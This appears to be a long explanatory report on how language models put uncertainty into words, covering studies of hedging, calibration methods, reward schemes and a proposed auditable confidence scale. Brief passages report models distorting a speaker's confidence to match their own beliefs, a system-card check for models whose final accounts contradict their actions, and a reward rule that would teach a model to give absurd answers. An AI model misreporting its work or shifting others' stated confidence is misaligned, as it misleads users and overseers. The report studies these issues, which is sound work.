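Asking the models to explain their numbers made each model's answers more consistent but increased the disagreement between models. It also caused some mistakes. In one trial, GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a 90 percent chance. Another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave "almost certain" a value of 1 because it was estimating how likely anyone was to type the text of the question.

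Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model converted consistently between numbers and words. They gave a model a number, such as 70, and asked for a word or short phrase to express it. In a separate query, they gave it that phrase and asked for a number. If it answered 75, the error was 5 points.

A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25, so anything worse than that is very poor. Some error is unavoidable because words are coarser than numbers. If a model uses $k$ evenly spaced levels, each covers $100/k$ points, and a random number within a level is on average a quarter of that width from the level's middle. The lowest possible average error is therefore $25/k$. The table gives results for eight of the models.

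| Model | Different numbers it gave back | Lowest possible error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

A model that perfectly used a scale with seven evenly spaced levels would still lose 3.6 points. GPT-5.5 lost only 4.5 with no published scale, so its vocabulary is already about as consistent as a seven-step scale could make it. Of the 19 models, four of the smallest did worse than if they had always answered 50, and Mistral 7B's results were indistinguishable from chance. When given the same number five times, Gemma 4 8B chose about three different phrases, while GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the same one.

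The test measures only whether a model interprets probability words the same way it uses them. A model that used "likely" for 30 percent and consistently interpreted it as 30 percent would get a perfect score but mislead readers.

### When the model disagrees with the speaker

Petridis and colleagues presented probability words on their own, but in real text a word is attached to a claim that the model may treat as true or false. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on 14 expressions to see whether this affects how the models interpret them.

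In the first experiment, ten language models read about a speaker's belief in a claim that nobody could check, such as her belief that it is "likely" that her boss has two pets, and estimated how likely the speaker thought the claim was. For each expression, 94 people had also given answers. Seven of the ten models agreed with the most common human answers better than individual people did on average.

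The researchers then tested trivia statements, some true and some false. A speaker's "likely" should convey the same confidence whether the claim is true or false. But the six best models rated the speaker's confidence an average of 7.0 points lower when the claim was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. On another 400 statements, nine of the ten models again gave lower ratings for false claims, with average gaps of about 6 to 17 points.

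This can change the confidence level when a model summarizes someone else's work. In June 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two invented studies whose authors had called their conclusions "probable". The headline for a study blaming climate change on human activity began "Scientists Conclude", while the one for a study linking early vaccination to autism began "Study Suggests Possible Link". Many readers would welcome the weaker vaccine headline because the claim is false, but a model that adjusts levels to fit its own beliefs could also weaken a lawyer's "should" without the client knowing. When a model reports an opinion or an intelligence estimate, it would be safer to copy the original level exactly and state any disagreement separately.

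### Choosing a word for a known number

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested the opposite skill, describing a numerical forecast in words. They simulated a forecasting program that produced 100 estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood or a patient having cancer. Estimates centered on 8 percent meant the event was improbable, and tightly clustered estimates meant the forecast was firm. Nine models each chose one term from a seven-step likelihood scale, with labels like the IPCC's, and one from a seven-step certainty scale.

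The researchers scored each model on whether it used stronger words for higher numbers, and marked it down for leaving some of the seven words unused. A perfect score is 1. A model that used only three of the words, in perfect order, would score 0.56 under one version of the penalty and 0.65 under another. The researchers called this measure calibration, but that term usually refers to whether "likely" events happen about as often as the word implies, which they didn't check because the events were imaginary.

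| Model | Score for likelihood | Score for certainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 |

Most of the other models were small, and most did considerably worse. They usually gave the same answer when shown the same forecast again, so their mistakes were mostly consistent. GPT-5.4 always gave the same answer. Its likelihood words were off by an average of 8 percentage points from the middle of each official range, compared with 24 to 41 points for the other models in that comparison.

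The models' scores didn't improve when the researchers gave them the central estimate and a measure of its firmness directly, instead of a list of 100 numbers from which to work out the forecast. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in choosing the words. For likelihood, this is easy to fix, because a program can look up the label for a number such as 72 percent in a table without using a language model.

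The certainty scores are harder to interpret. All nine models used cautious phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the numbers. Human intelligence analysts similarly rate most of their judgments "moderate". However, the test may have made the models look worse than they were. Even in the test's least firm forecasts, the standard deviation of the estimates was only about 7 percentage points. Few people would describe "45 percent, give or take 7" as "completely uncertain", but a model lost points if it never used that phrase.

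The scores for certainty words also depended on how firmness was measured. The researchers had set the firmness of each forecast by the amount of imaginary data behind it, but with the same amount of data, estimates near 5 percent are less spread out than estimates near 50 percent. When the researchers scored the certainty words against the actual spread, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. A developer who wanted an AI to report both a probability and the strength of its evidence would have more work to do on the strength of evidence.

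### Do a model's hedges match its own confidence?

So far, the models have described either someone else's belief or a number they were given. When a model answers a question, it has to express its own confidence without being given a number.

In 2024, Yona and colleagues measured the faithfulness of five models from Google and OpenAI on factual questions, many of them about obscure people and things. To stop a model from scoring well just because it was usually sure, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by internal confidence $c$ and gave each group equal weight. A model that always sounded certain would then have an expected faithfulness of

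$$1 - \int_0^1 (1-c)\,dc = 0.5$$

which makes 0.5 the score to beat.

With an ordinary prompt, all five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and never hedged, even when their repeated answers contradicted each other. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one set of questions, but every other score stayed below 0.60. Adding a few examples of good hedging to the prompt brought Gemini Ultra back down to 0.53 on the same questions. The models were hedging some answers despite high confidence and stating others flatly despite low confidence.

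Readers can correct for wording that is consistently too strong, as long as stronger wording goes with higher confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) therefore also measures the rank correlation between wording and internal confidence, which tests only this ordering, not overall strength. In the same year, Eikema and colleagues reported that even capable models gave varying answers to a repeated question without hedging to match the variation.

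By May 2026, some models hedged without being told to, but not very usefully. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 142 factual questions, along with a version of each that left out a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A sensible response to the second version is to ask which chief. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer the incomplete questions about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52 percent of the guesses were wrong, compared with 39 percent of answers to the full questions.

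Their wording gave little sign that they were guessing. Wrong answers contained a hedge 27 percent of the time when the detail was missing and 22 percent when it wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall, three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64 percent versus 40 percent), but hedging only weakly separated wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 means no separation.

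Sixty percent of the answers without a hedge were right, which is only slightly better than "more likely than not" on the tax lawyers' scale. Most readers would surely take a flat statement to express much more confidence than that. The percentages depend on the mix of questions, half of which were deliberately incomplete. The study measured informativeness, not faithfulness, because the researchers had no token probabilities and asked each question only once.

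### Comparing the signals

Terranova and colleagues compared four signals of confidence in 23 open models: token probabilities, agreement among ten answers, a stated percentage and a hedge. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages and converted the hedges into numbers using ratings from native speakers.

Token probabilities had the lowest calibration error, followed by repeated answers, hedges and stated percentages. So the models had a better estimate available than the one they expressed. This is encouraging for a fixed scale, because a developer could use the better estimate to choose the level. It's also a reason not to rely on the percentage a model states.

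Asking models to state their confidence in words may also affect the underlying estimate. The token probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.11 when the models gave only the letter of their answer, and 0.28 when they also had to describe their confidence in words, after seeing some examples.

But people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so the researchers removed the answer options and tested five medium-sized models on 500 questions per language.

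| Signal | Answers right | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 28% | 0.537 | 0.489 | 0.554 |
| Hedge | 25% | 0.490 | 0.405 | 0.564 |

Hedges now did better than average token probability, but both signals were bad. If a model had labeled every answer "25 percent likely", its Brier score would have been about 0.19, less than half the score for hedges. Neither signal did much to separate right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. Better wording alone couldn't fix that, because the average token probability contained little information for the words to express. Repeated answers or a probe might have done better, but this part of the study didn't include them.

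Terranova and colleagues conclude that models can't faithfully translate their uncertainty into words. Their results support this only indirectly, because they scored each signal against the right answers and not against the other signals. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 80 percent and writes "probably", which readers take to mean 80 percent, but its answers are right half the time. Both signals have a calibration error of 0.3, yet the wording matches the model's internal confidence exactly. The 2024 experiment on Google's and OpenAI's models provides more direct evidence about faithfulness, but it used much older models.

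Training a model to follow instructions made token probabilities and repeated answers better at separating right answers from wrong ones but worse calibrated. It also improved the calibration of hedges and stated percentages. Larger models were generally better calibrated. English had a lower calibration error than every other language except French, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. A company that checked its scale only in English would therefore probably overestimate how well calibrated it was.

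### Evidence on the newest models

The most recent commercial models in these experiments are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. None of the experiments tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, whose announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, is dated November 9, 2026.

Researchers have rechecked some of the older findings on intermediate models. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5, models have interpreted probability words broadly as people do. Hedging was still only weakly connected to accuracy in 2026, though this was found in open models that are less capable than the leading commercial ones. It is less certain whether a model's own beliefs still affect how it interprets other people's probability words. Petridis and colleagues left out the surrounding claims, so GPT-5.5 could have the same bias as GPT-4, or none.

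Developers publish some evidence about honesty in *system cards*, the reports on testing that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated check for training episodes in which a model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. On tasks that several models shared, the rate was 0.59 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18 percent for Mythos 5.1. This is a real improvement in how honestly models report their actions, but a model could report every action truthfully and still write "probably" before every guess, however likely each one was.

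The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, describes an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific tasks, including one involving viruses that infect bacteria (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". For example, it overestimated how original a small change to existing work was. This was a judgment about the quality of the model's advice, not a calibration error calculated from stated probabilities. It suggests that even a very capable model can be too sure of its own ideas on questions with no answer key.

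## Methods for making a model's words match its confidence

The models in these experiments mostly hedged the way their ordinary training had taught them to. A developer who wants better hedges can write instructions, train the model further, or run a program that edits each answer before the user sees it. Researchers have tried all three and improved the match between words and confidence, though mostly with small models and one-line answers.

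### What developers ask of their models

The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells a model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The model should express it more explicitly when it is less certain or when a mistake would have worse consequences.

OpenAI also suggests phrases for expressing uncertainty. A model with no leading guess can write "I don't know". If it has a guess with a "decent likelihood of being wrong", it can write "I think", "I believe" or "It might be". OpenAI doesn't give a probability for "decent likelihood", so "I think" could cover both a guess that is 40 percent likely to be right and one that is 85 percent likely.

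By default, OpenAI does not want a model to attach percentages to its own uncertainty. That rules out "likely (55–80%)", the format readers followed best in experiments, unless the user or a company building a product on the model asks for it. OpenAI does allow a model to give a range when it is unsure of a quantity. A model that is unsure how many large animal species died out in the last ice age may answer "100–150", but OpenAI counts answering just "127" as a violation.

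The same passage ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It gives the example of MD5 hashes, which are codes that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model that gives it correctly but adds "If I remember correctly" commits a minor fault. The hash of "gremlin" is obscure, so the model should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Giving a wrong hash is a violation even if the model writes "I believe" before it, though stating it flatly is worse.

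OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates to the document on December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026. The August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed guidance for older models, so some of the October wording may have changed. The notes also describe the document as an outline of intended behavior, so it doesn't show how the models actually behave.

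Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. Its list of honesty properties, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, includes being calibrated. Claude should base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning. It should also not convey more or less confidence than it has, which is a demand for faithfulness.

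Neither company defines any probability words. A lawyer following these rules would know not to overstate an opinion, but not whether to express a 65 percent chance as "I think" or "It might be".

### Whether an instruction is enough

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a user simply tells a model to hedge if it is unsure. To score the results, they needed a way to turn any hedged sentence into a number.

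Researchers had four commercial models write sentences at five levels of confidence, from firm answers to refusals. Online workers rated how confident 10,000 of these sentences sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, with five workers for each sentence. The researchers then trained a small program on some of the ratings to predict how confident people would find a new sentence. Its typical error on the test sentences was about 7 points, compared with 14 for GPT-5. It scored a set of questions in about a second, while GPT-5 took 11 minutes.

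The test sentences were unusually easy, however. The researchers discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for a sentence's intended level, which left only 12,762 of the 50,000. This removed much of the disagreement between readers that makes probability words unreliable. They then tested the program on the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings.

The table shows how four models did on SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions.

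| Model | Calibration error, ordinary prompt | Calibration error, told to hedge | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The instruction greatly improved Claude Sonnet 4 and did almost nothing for GPT-5. Part of Claude's improvement may come from declining to answer. Tao and colleagues left refusals out of the calibration error and counted them as zero confidence in the AUROC, so a model can improve both figures by refusing questions it would get wrong, even if its hedging doesn't improve. GPT-5's hedges improved when it used about 1,000 more tokens to reason before answering.

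### Training on agreement among answers

Eikema and colleagues change the model itself, with a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It has five steps:

1. Ask the model each of 5,654 factual questions ten times.
2. For each answer, find the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. Look up that share in a nine-step table, which runs from "impossible" (10 percent or less) to "certain" (over 90 percent) and draws on research into how people read the words.
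4. Have a second model work the phrase into the answer.
5. Train the original model on the hedged answers, so that it learns to produce them directly.

Suppose six of the ten answers name Woody Allen as a film's director. Each of the six agrees with five of the other nine, or 56 percent, so each becomes "It is likely that Woody Allen directed it." If the remaining four answers name four different people, each becomes "It is impossible that" followed by the name. All ten go into the training data. The model should keep producing the same mix of names, but with a confidence label on each.

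The method doesn't require knowing who really directed the film, so it takes little time and computing power. Preparing the training data took 15 hours, and training each model took about two and a half hours on one chip.

Training raised the faithfulness score of OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, from 0.52 to 0.78, where 0.5 means that wording and internal confidence are unrelated. Telling the untrained model to hedge had raised the score only to 0.58. The training questions covered a few kinds of fact, such as people's occupations and birthplaces, but the model also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of trivia questions. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

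Eikema and colleagues also repeated the training with nine different phrases, from "highly improbable" to "definite", and the model scored 0.80. The model apparently learned whatever table it was given, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to impose a published scale. But the researchers also updated the scoring instructions to match the new phrases, so the scores apply to readers who know the table, and most readers of a chatbot's answers won't.

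The trained model also often used the lowest levels in the table. On the main test set, 34 percent of its answers contained "impossible" and another 20 percent "almost impossible". When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley had. That reply may match the model's confidence, but it only names someone who probably wasn't the director, and the user wanted to know who was. "Impossible" is also too strong a word for an answer with up to a one-in-ten chance of being right. A scale for chatbots would need a minimum confidence, below which the model writes "I don't know" and perhaps offers its guess separately.

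Tao and colleagues tried similar training on Qwen3-8B. They measured agreement among ten answers to each of 200 SimpleQA questions and sorted the questions into five confidence levels. They then paired each question with 40 sentences that commercial models had written at the matching level, and trained Qwen on the resulting 8,000 examples. They used people's ratings in the program that scored the hedges, but not in this training.

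| Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, SimpleQA | Calibration error, NQ-Open | AUROC, SimpleQA | AUROC, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.778 | 0.440 | 0.479 | 0.501 |
| Told to hedge, no training | 0.715 | 0.407 | 0.663 | 0.565 |
| After training | 0.755 | 0.284 | 0.577 | 0.733 |

On SimpleQA, training helped less than telling the model to hedge. Training helped much more on NQ-Open, an easier dataset that wasn't used in training. A likely reason is that Qwen gets few SimpleQA questions right and often repeats the same wrong answer. The agreement signal had a calibration error of 0.49 on those questions, so hedges that followed it perfectly would still have been badly calibrated.

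The training sentences may have added another problem, because the instructions that Tao and colleagues published for writing them include the correct answer. A model that had given three different wrong names might then learn to write the right name with "possibly" in front of it, although it had never produced that name. The hedge would be based on the model's uncertainty among the wrong names. Eikema and colleagues avoid this by hedging only what the model itself wrote.

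### Correcting the wording afterward

Neither form of training compares the model's confidence with the facts, so an overconfident model can learn to report its confidence faithfully and still mislead people. Yeh and colleagues add that comparison in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026). Their system rewrites the model's answers without changing the model.

It starts by estimating how readers would interpret the original wording. Three small language models each rate the sentence three times. The system summarizes the nine ratings as a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The mean, $\mu = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is the average reading, and the concentration, $\kappa = \alpha+\beta$, is higher when the ratings agree more closely. (The system can also start from token probabilities or from agreement among repeated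 answers.)

The next step corrects the mean with a formula fitted to questions whose answers the researchers know:

$$\mu' = \sigma\!\left(w \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose an answer sounds 90 percent sure, with $\alpha = 9$ and $\beta = 1$, and the fitted values are $w = 0.5$ and $b = -0.7$. The corrected mean is about 60 percent. The concentration stays at 10, so the new parameters are about $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 4$.

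The system then searches a list of hedging phrases, each with its own Beta distribution, for the 30 whose means are nearest to the target. It keeps the five whose full distributions are closest, and another model uses them to rewrite the answer.

Like the blanket "70 percent" label, this kind of correction can't distinguish between answers that all sound the same. If a model states everything flatly, every sentence conveys about 90 percent confidence before correction and about 60 percent after. Agreement among 20 repeated answers generally worked best as a starting point, because it varies from question to question even when the wording doesn't.

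Yeh and colleagues tested five open models on exam questions (MMLU), reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They also fitted the correction on one set and applied it to the others. The table shows the average fall in calibration error when the system started from repeated answers.

| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
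|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Every correction helped on every question set, and the one derived from TruthfulQA worked better on the exam questions than the one derived from the exam questions themselves. Yeh and colleagues explain that the models' errors on the exam questions had too weak a pattern to produce a firm correction. A correction derived from one subject works on another only if the models err in the same direction on both. A formula that lowers every confidence estimate would make calibration worse on a subject where a model was already too cautious, as the Canadian intelligence analysts were.

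Having a program select each phrase from a list also seems more reliable than asking a model to choose one. When the researchers gave the rewriting model the corrected curve and let it choose its own words, the wording followed the target much less closely and calibration was worse.

The evaluation is somewhat circular, because the same three small models rated how confident each phrase on the list sounds and judged the finished answers. Yeh and colleagues checked these judges against Tao and colleagues' human ratings, but no people read the rewritten answers. The system could be choosing phrases that suit its judges better than they suit human readers.

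Yeh and colleagues also report large improvements in their Faithfulness Divergence measure. It treats the Beta distribution as a reader's belief, updates it once the reader learns whether the answer was right, and multiplies the size of the change by the concentration. For the answer with $\alpha = 9$ and $\beta = 1$, the result is about 0.05 if the answer is right and 3.7 if it is wrong. Because the calculation doesn't use the model's internal confidence, it measures how much the truth surprises the reader, not faithfulness.

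It isn't a proper scoring rule either. If 90 percent of such answers are right, wording that conveys 90 percent has an expected divergence of 0.42. Wording that conveys 75 percent with the same concentration scores better, at 0.28, even though it understates the accuracy of the answers. Some of the reported improvement could therefore come from excessive caution, so the calibration errors in the table are a better guide.

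### Rewarding accurate confidence

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many answers, a grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 10 percent chance of being right then does best by guessing, and how sure it sounds doesn't affect its score.

A proper scoring rule can supply the missing incentive. Mehul Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), had a model state a numerical confidence $c$ with each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from the usual reward:

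$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer's real chance of being right is $p$, the model earns most by stating $c = p$, and its expected reward is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This rises with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper scoring rules lack this second property. A common alternative adds the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome to the reward for correctness. With that rule, an honest 50 percent answer has an expected reward of $0.5 + \ln 0.5$, or about −0.19. A deliberately absurd answer labeled "0 percent" earns 0, so the model would learn to give absurd answers with perfectly calibrated confidence.

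Damani and colleagues found that their reward greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions the model had not trained on. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse.

A developer could apply the same reward to words by giving each level on a published scale a number. The model would maximize its reward by choosing the level whose number was closest to its estimate. If the developer used the midpoints of the levels in the American intelligence scale, "likely" would be 67.5 percent and "very likely" would be 87.5, so the model would switch between them at 77.5 percent instead of the official 80. The developer would have to adjust the numbers slightly to make the reward match the official definitions.

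Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues proposed a simpler scheme in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that most tests of AI models encourage bluffing because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. Their remedy is to state a *confidence target*, $t$, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is

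$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. If the target is 0.75, a wrong answer costs $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points and the expected score is $4p - 3$. A model that is 80 percent sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70 percent sure expects to lose 0.2.

This resembles a legal threshold such as substantial authority, but losing a tax dispute doesn't by itself bring a penalty. The penalty depends on how strong the taxpayer's position was. A model that answers with 80 percent confidence and is wrong loses 3 points, however good its reasons were. Answering at that confidence raises its score only on average, over many questions.

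The penalties also differ in size. If the IRS examined every return and charged the 20 percent penalty on every failed position, however strong, claiming a doubtful deduction would be like answering a question where a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses 0.2 points. The claim would be worth making whenever its chance of success was above one in six. Raising that threshold to 75 percent would require a penalty of three times the disputed tax. Tax law can use a smaller penalty because it applies only to positions that someone has judged too weak, but judging each position takes far more work than marking an answer right or wrong.

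Confidence targets, like the tax penalties, give a model no reason to be precise above the threshold. At a target of 0.75, a model treats an answer it is 76 percent sure of the same as one it is 99 percent sure of. Asking the same question at several targets would narrow the range. If a model answers at 0.5 and 0.75 but declines at 0.9, it is acting as though its confidence is between 75 and 90 percent, and a program could attach the matching label.

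A single score could also cover several confidence levels by giving hedged answers their own point values. OpenAI ranks the outcomes but doesn't assign them numbers. Suppose an unhedged right answer earns 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.5 and no answer 0, while a hedged wrong answer loses 0.5 and an unhedged wrong answer loses 5. The model should then decline to answer when its confidence is below 50 percent, hedge from 50 to 90 percent and answer without hedging above 90 percent. If an unhedged wrong answer lost only 2 points, the model should stop hedging at 75 percent. Both schemes follow OpenAI's ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it stops hedging.

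Kalai and colleagues offered an argument and a scoring rule but did not train a model to show that confidence targets work. All reward schemes of this kind also need questions with known answers. A grader can check a birth date but can't easily check whether saffron tea will help a particular person with mild depression.

### Longer answers and newer models

Nearly all these results come from answers that make a single claim. Long answers contain many claims, and hedging each one correctly doesn't tell readers how much to trust the whole answer. If a biography makes ten independent claims and each is 90 percent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent.

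In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Neil Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, to express confidence in long texts. They sampled several passages on the same subject, had another model summarize them with statements of confidence that reflected how much the passages agreed, and trained Llama 2 on the summaries. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a simulated reader used each passage the model wrote to answer related questions and gave probabilities for its answers. The model received a higher reward when those probabilities were accurate. The trained model was better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy alone, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to biomedical questions and biographies.

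The more recent methods have not yet been put to the same test. Eikema and colleagues expect that long answers will require careful work on splitting the text into claims and placing the hedges. Their models had 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the largest that Yeh and colleagues tested had 31 billion. Tao and colleagues tested commercial models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026, but they changed only the instructions.

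Outsiders usually can't retrain the leading commercial models freely, so the companies would have to apply most of these methods themselves. The rewriting system is an exception because it can work on the text of any chatbot's answers. Its best version needs 20 answers to each question, which costs little when the answer is a name. But OpenAI now sells models that can work on a software project for hours, and repeating such a project 20 times to choose a confidence phrase such as "very likely" would be very expensive.

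## How a scale for AI answers could be defined and audited

Training can bring a model's words closer to its confidence, but users can't tell whether a company has done this well unless someone records how often the model's claims at each confidence level prove right. Companies and researchers have already applied confidence scales to AI answers, though most haven't defined the levels precisely enough to make such a record possible.

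### Existing scales

In July 2024, Paxton AI, which sells a legal research tool, began labeling each answer with low, medium or high confidence. According to LawNext's *Paxton AI Releases Benchmarking Data Showing 94% Accuracy* (2024), the label depends on the relevance of the answer, the evidence for it and the complexity of the question. Paxton's help page *Confidence Indicator* shows how revising a question can raise the rating. A lawyer who writes only that a serious custody matter involves Pennsylvania and New York gets a low rating. Describing the family raises it to medium, and asking what courts in each state consider raises it to high.

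Paxton's confidence label helps lawyers ask clearer questions, but a clear question can still get a wrong answer. Paxton doesn't attach a probability to any level. The company reported 93.82 percent accuracy on 1,600 test tasks, but that overall figure doesn't show whether "high" answers are right more often than "low" ones.

In *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, Atf and Lewis (2025) tie each level of uncertainty to an action. The system gives a full answer with a disclaimer when uncertainty is low, gives a partial answer and points to an authority when it is medium, and warns the user and recommends an expert when it is high. Each response includes a one-sentence reason.

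Atf and Lewis tested the system on 20 invented medical and legal prompts, and it chose the intended level for 10 of them. Always choosing "medium" would have been right for eight. The program picked levels by looking for keywords, such as hedges, in the model's answer, so it could label a guess "low uncertainty" if the model stated it without hedging. Atf and Lewis avoided probabilities because people often misinterpret them. As a result, they could compare the levels only with their own labels, not with how often the answers were right.

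Others have argued for standard labels without specifying them in this detail. A 2026 article in Cybersecurity Law & Strategy compares AI models to a junior associate who delivers every memo with the same confidence, so that a supervisor can't tell which parts to check. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) recommends that British intelligence assessors adopt standard terms for the limitations of AI-based findings, and calls for a formal accreditation program for the AI systems involved.

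*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has the most precisely defined of these scales. In an experiment, models rated their own answers on ten levels, each covering ten percentage points. "Chances are slight" meant 20 to 30 percent, for example, and "highly likely" meant 80 to 90. An auditor could check this scale, although the researchers didn't design it for chatbot users.

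### An illustrative scale

The scale below is an invented example, and no company or study has proposed it.

| Printed with the claim | What the answer must add |
|---|---|
| At least 95% (almost certain) | A source |
| 75–95% (very likely) | A source and the main reason for doubt |
| 50–75% (more likely than not) | The best evidence on each side |
| No level, if below 50% | "I don't know", and what would settle the question |

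The number comes first and the words roughly fit ordinary usage, in line with the experiments on readers. Each level also has an upper limit, so labeling a near-certain claim "very likely" is a mistake.

Using only three levels keeps the audit manageable. If an auditor needs 400 claims to test one level, three levels take 1,200 judgments and ten take 4,000. Grouping the estimates should lose little accuracy, because the widest level here covers 25 percentage points, the same as "likely" on the scale used by American intelligence agencies.

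However, a model shouldn't have to choose directly from so few levels. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked models to rate their confidence on scales of different lengths. Ratings from 0 to 5 were the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ratings from 0 to 20 worked best on average, ahead of the usual 0 to 100. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues shortened their list of likelihood words from seven to five, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.96 to 0.79, although some of the words changed too.

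A better arrangement is for the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 20 and for a program to convert that rating into one of the three levels, using the model's past accuracy. The conversion would correct for overconfidence. In Dai and Wang's results from the 0 to 100 scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79 percent of the time when it gave its confidence as 100, and GPT-5.2 was right 85 percent of the time when it gave 95. The program would print "75–95% (very likely)" in both cases.

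The levels measure probability because an auditor can compare a probability with outcomes. The model describes the strength of its evidence in the reasons it gives for its level. British intelligence assessors rate that strength separately as high, moderate or low, and *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* lists the factors they consider: the information available, how rigorously they analyzed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. A model could use the same checklist to write its reasons. It would not have to choose a second label, which even GPT-5.4 did poorly. The scale requires more explanation at lower levels, as the SEC staff does for tax opinions. An auditor can check the reasons too, for instance by confirming that a cited trial exists.

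Here is how a chatbot could answer the question about saffron tea at each level. The trials are invented.

| Answer | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| "There is a 50–75% chance (more likely than not) that daily saffron tea relieves mild depression better than a placebo. Two small trials found a benefit, but a third found none." | A few relevant trials that lean toward a benefit but disagree |
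| "There is a 75–95% chance (very likely) that daily saffron tea relieves mild depression better than a placebo. Four of five trials found a benefit, but only one was large." | Mostly consistent trials with one important weakness |
| "It is at least 95% certain (almost certain) that daily saffron tea relieves mild depression better than a placebo. Six large trials by separate teams all found a benefit." | Large, consistent trials by independent teams, with no serious flaw in common |

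The original wording, "may support mood", was too vague to check, so these answers specify the tea, the condition and the comparison. They give the chance that the claim is right, not the share of drinkers who benefit, which the answer should state separately.

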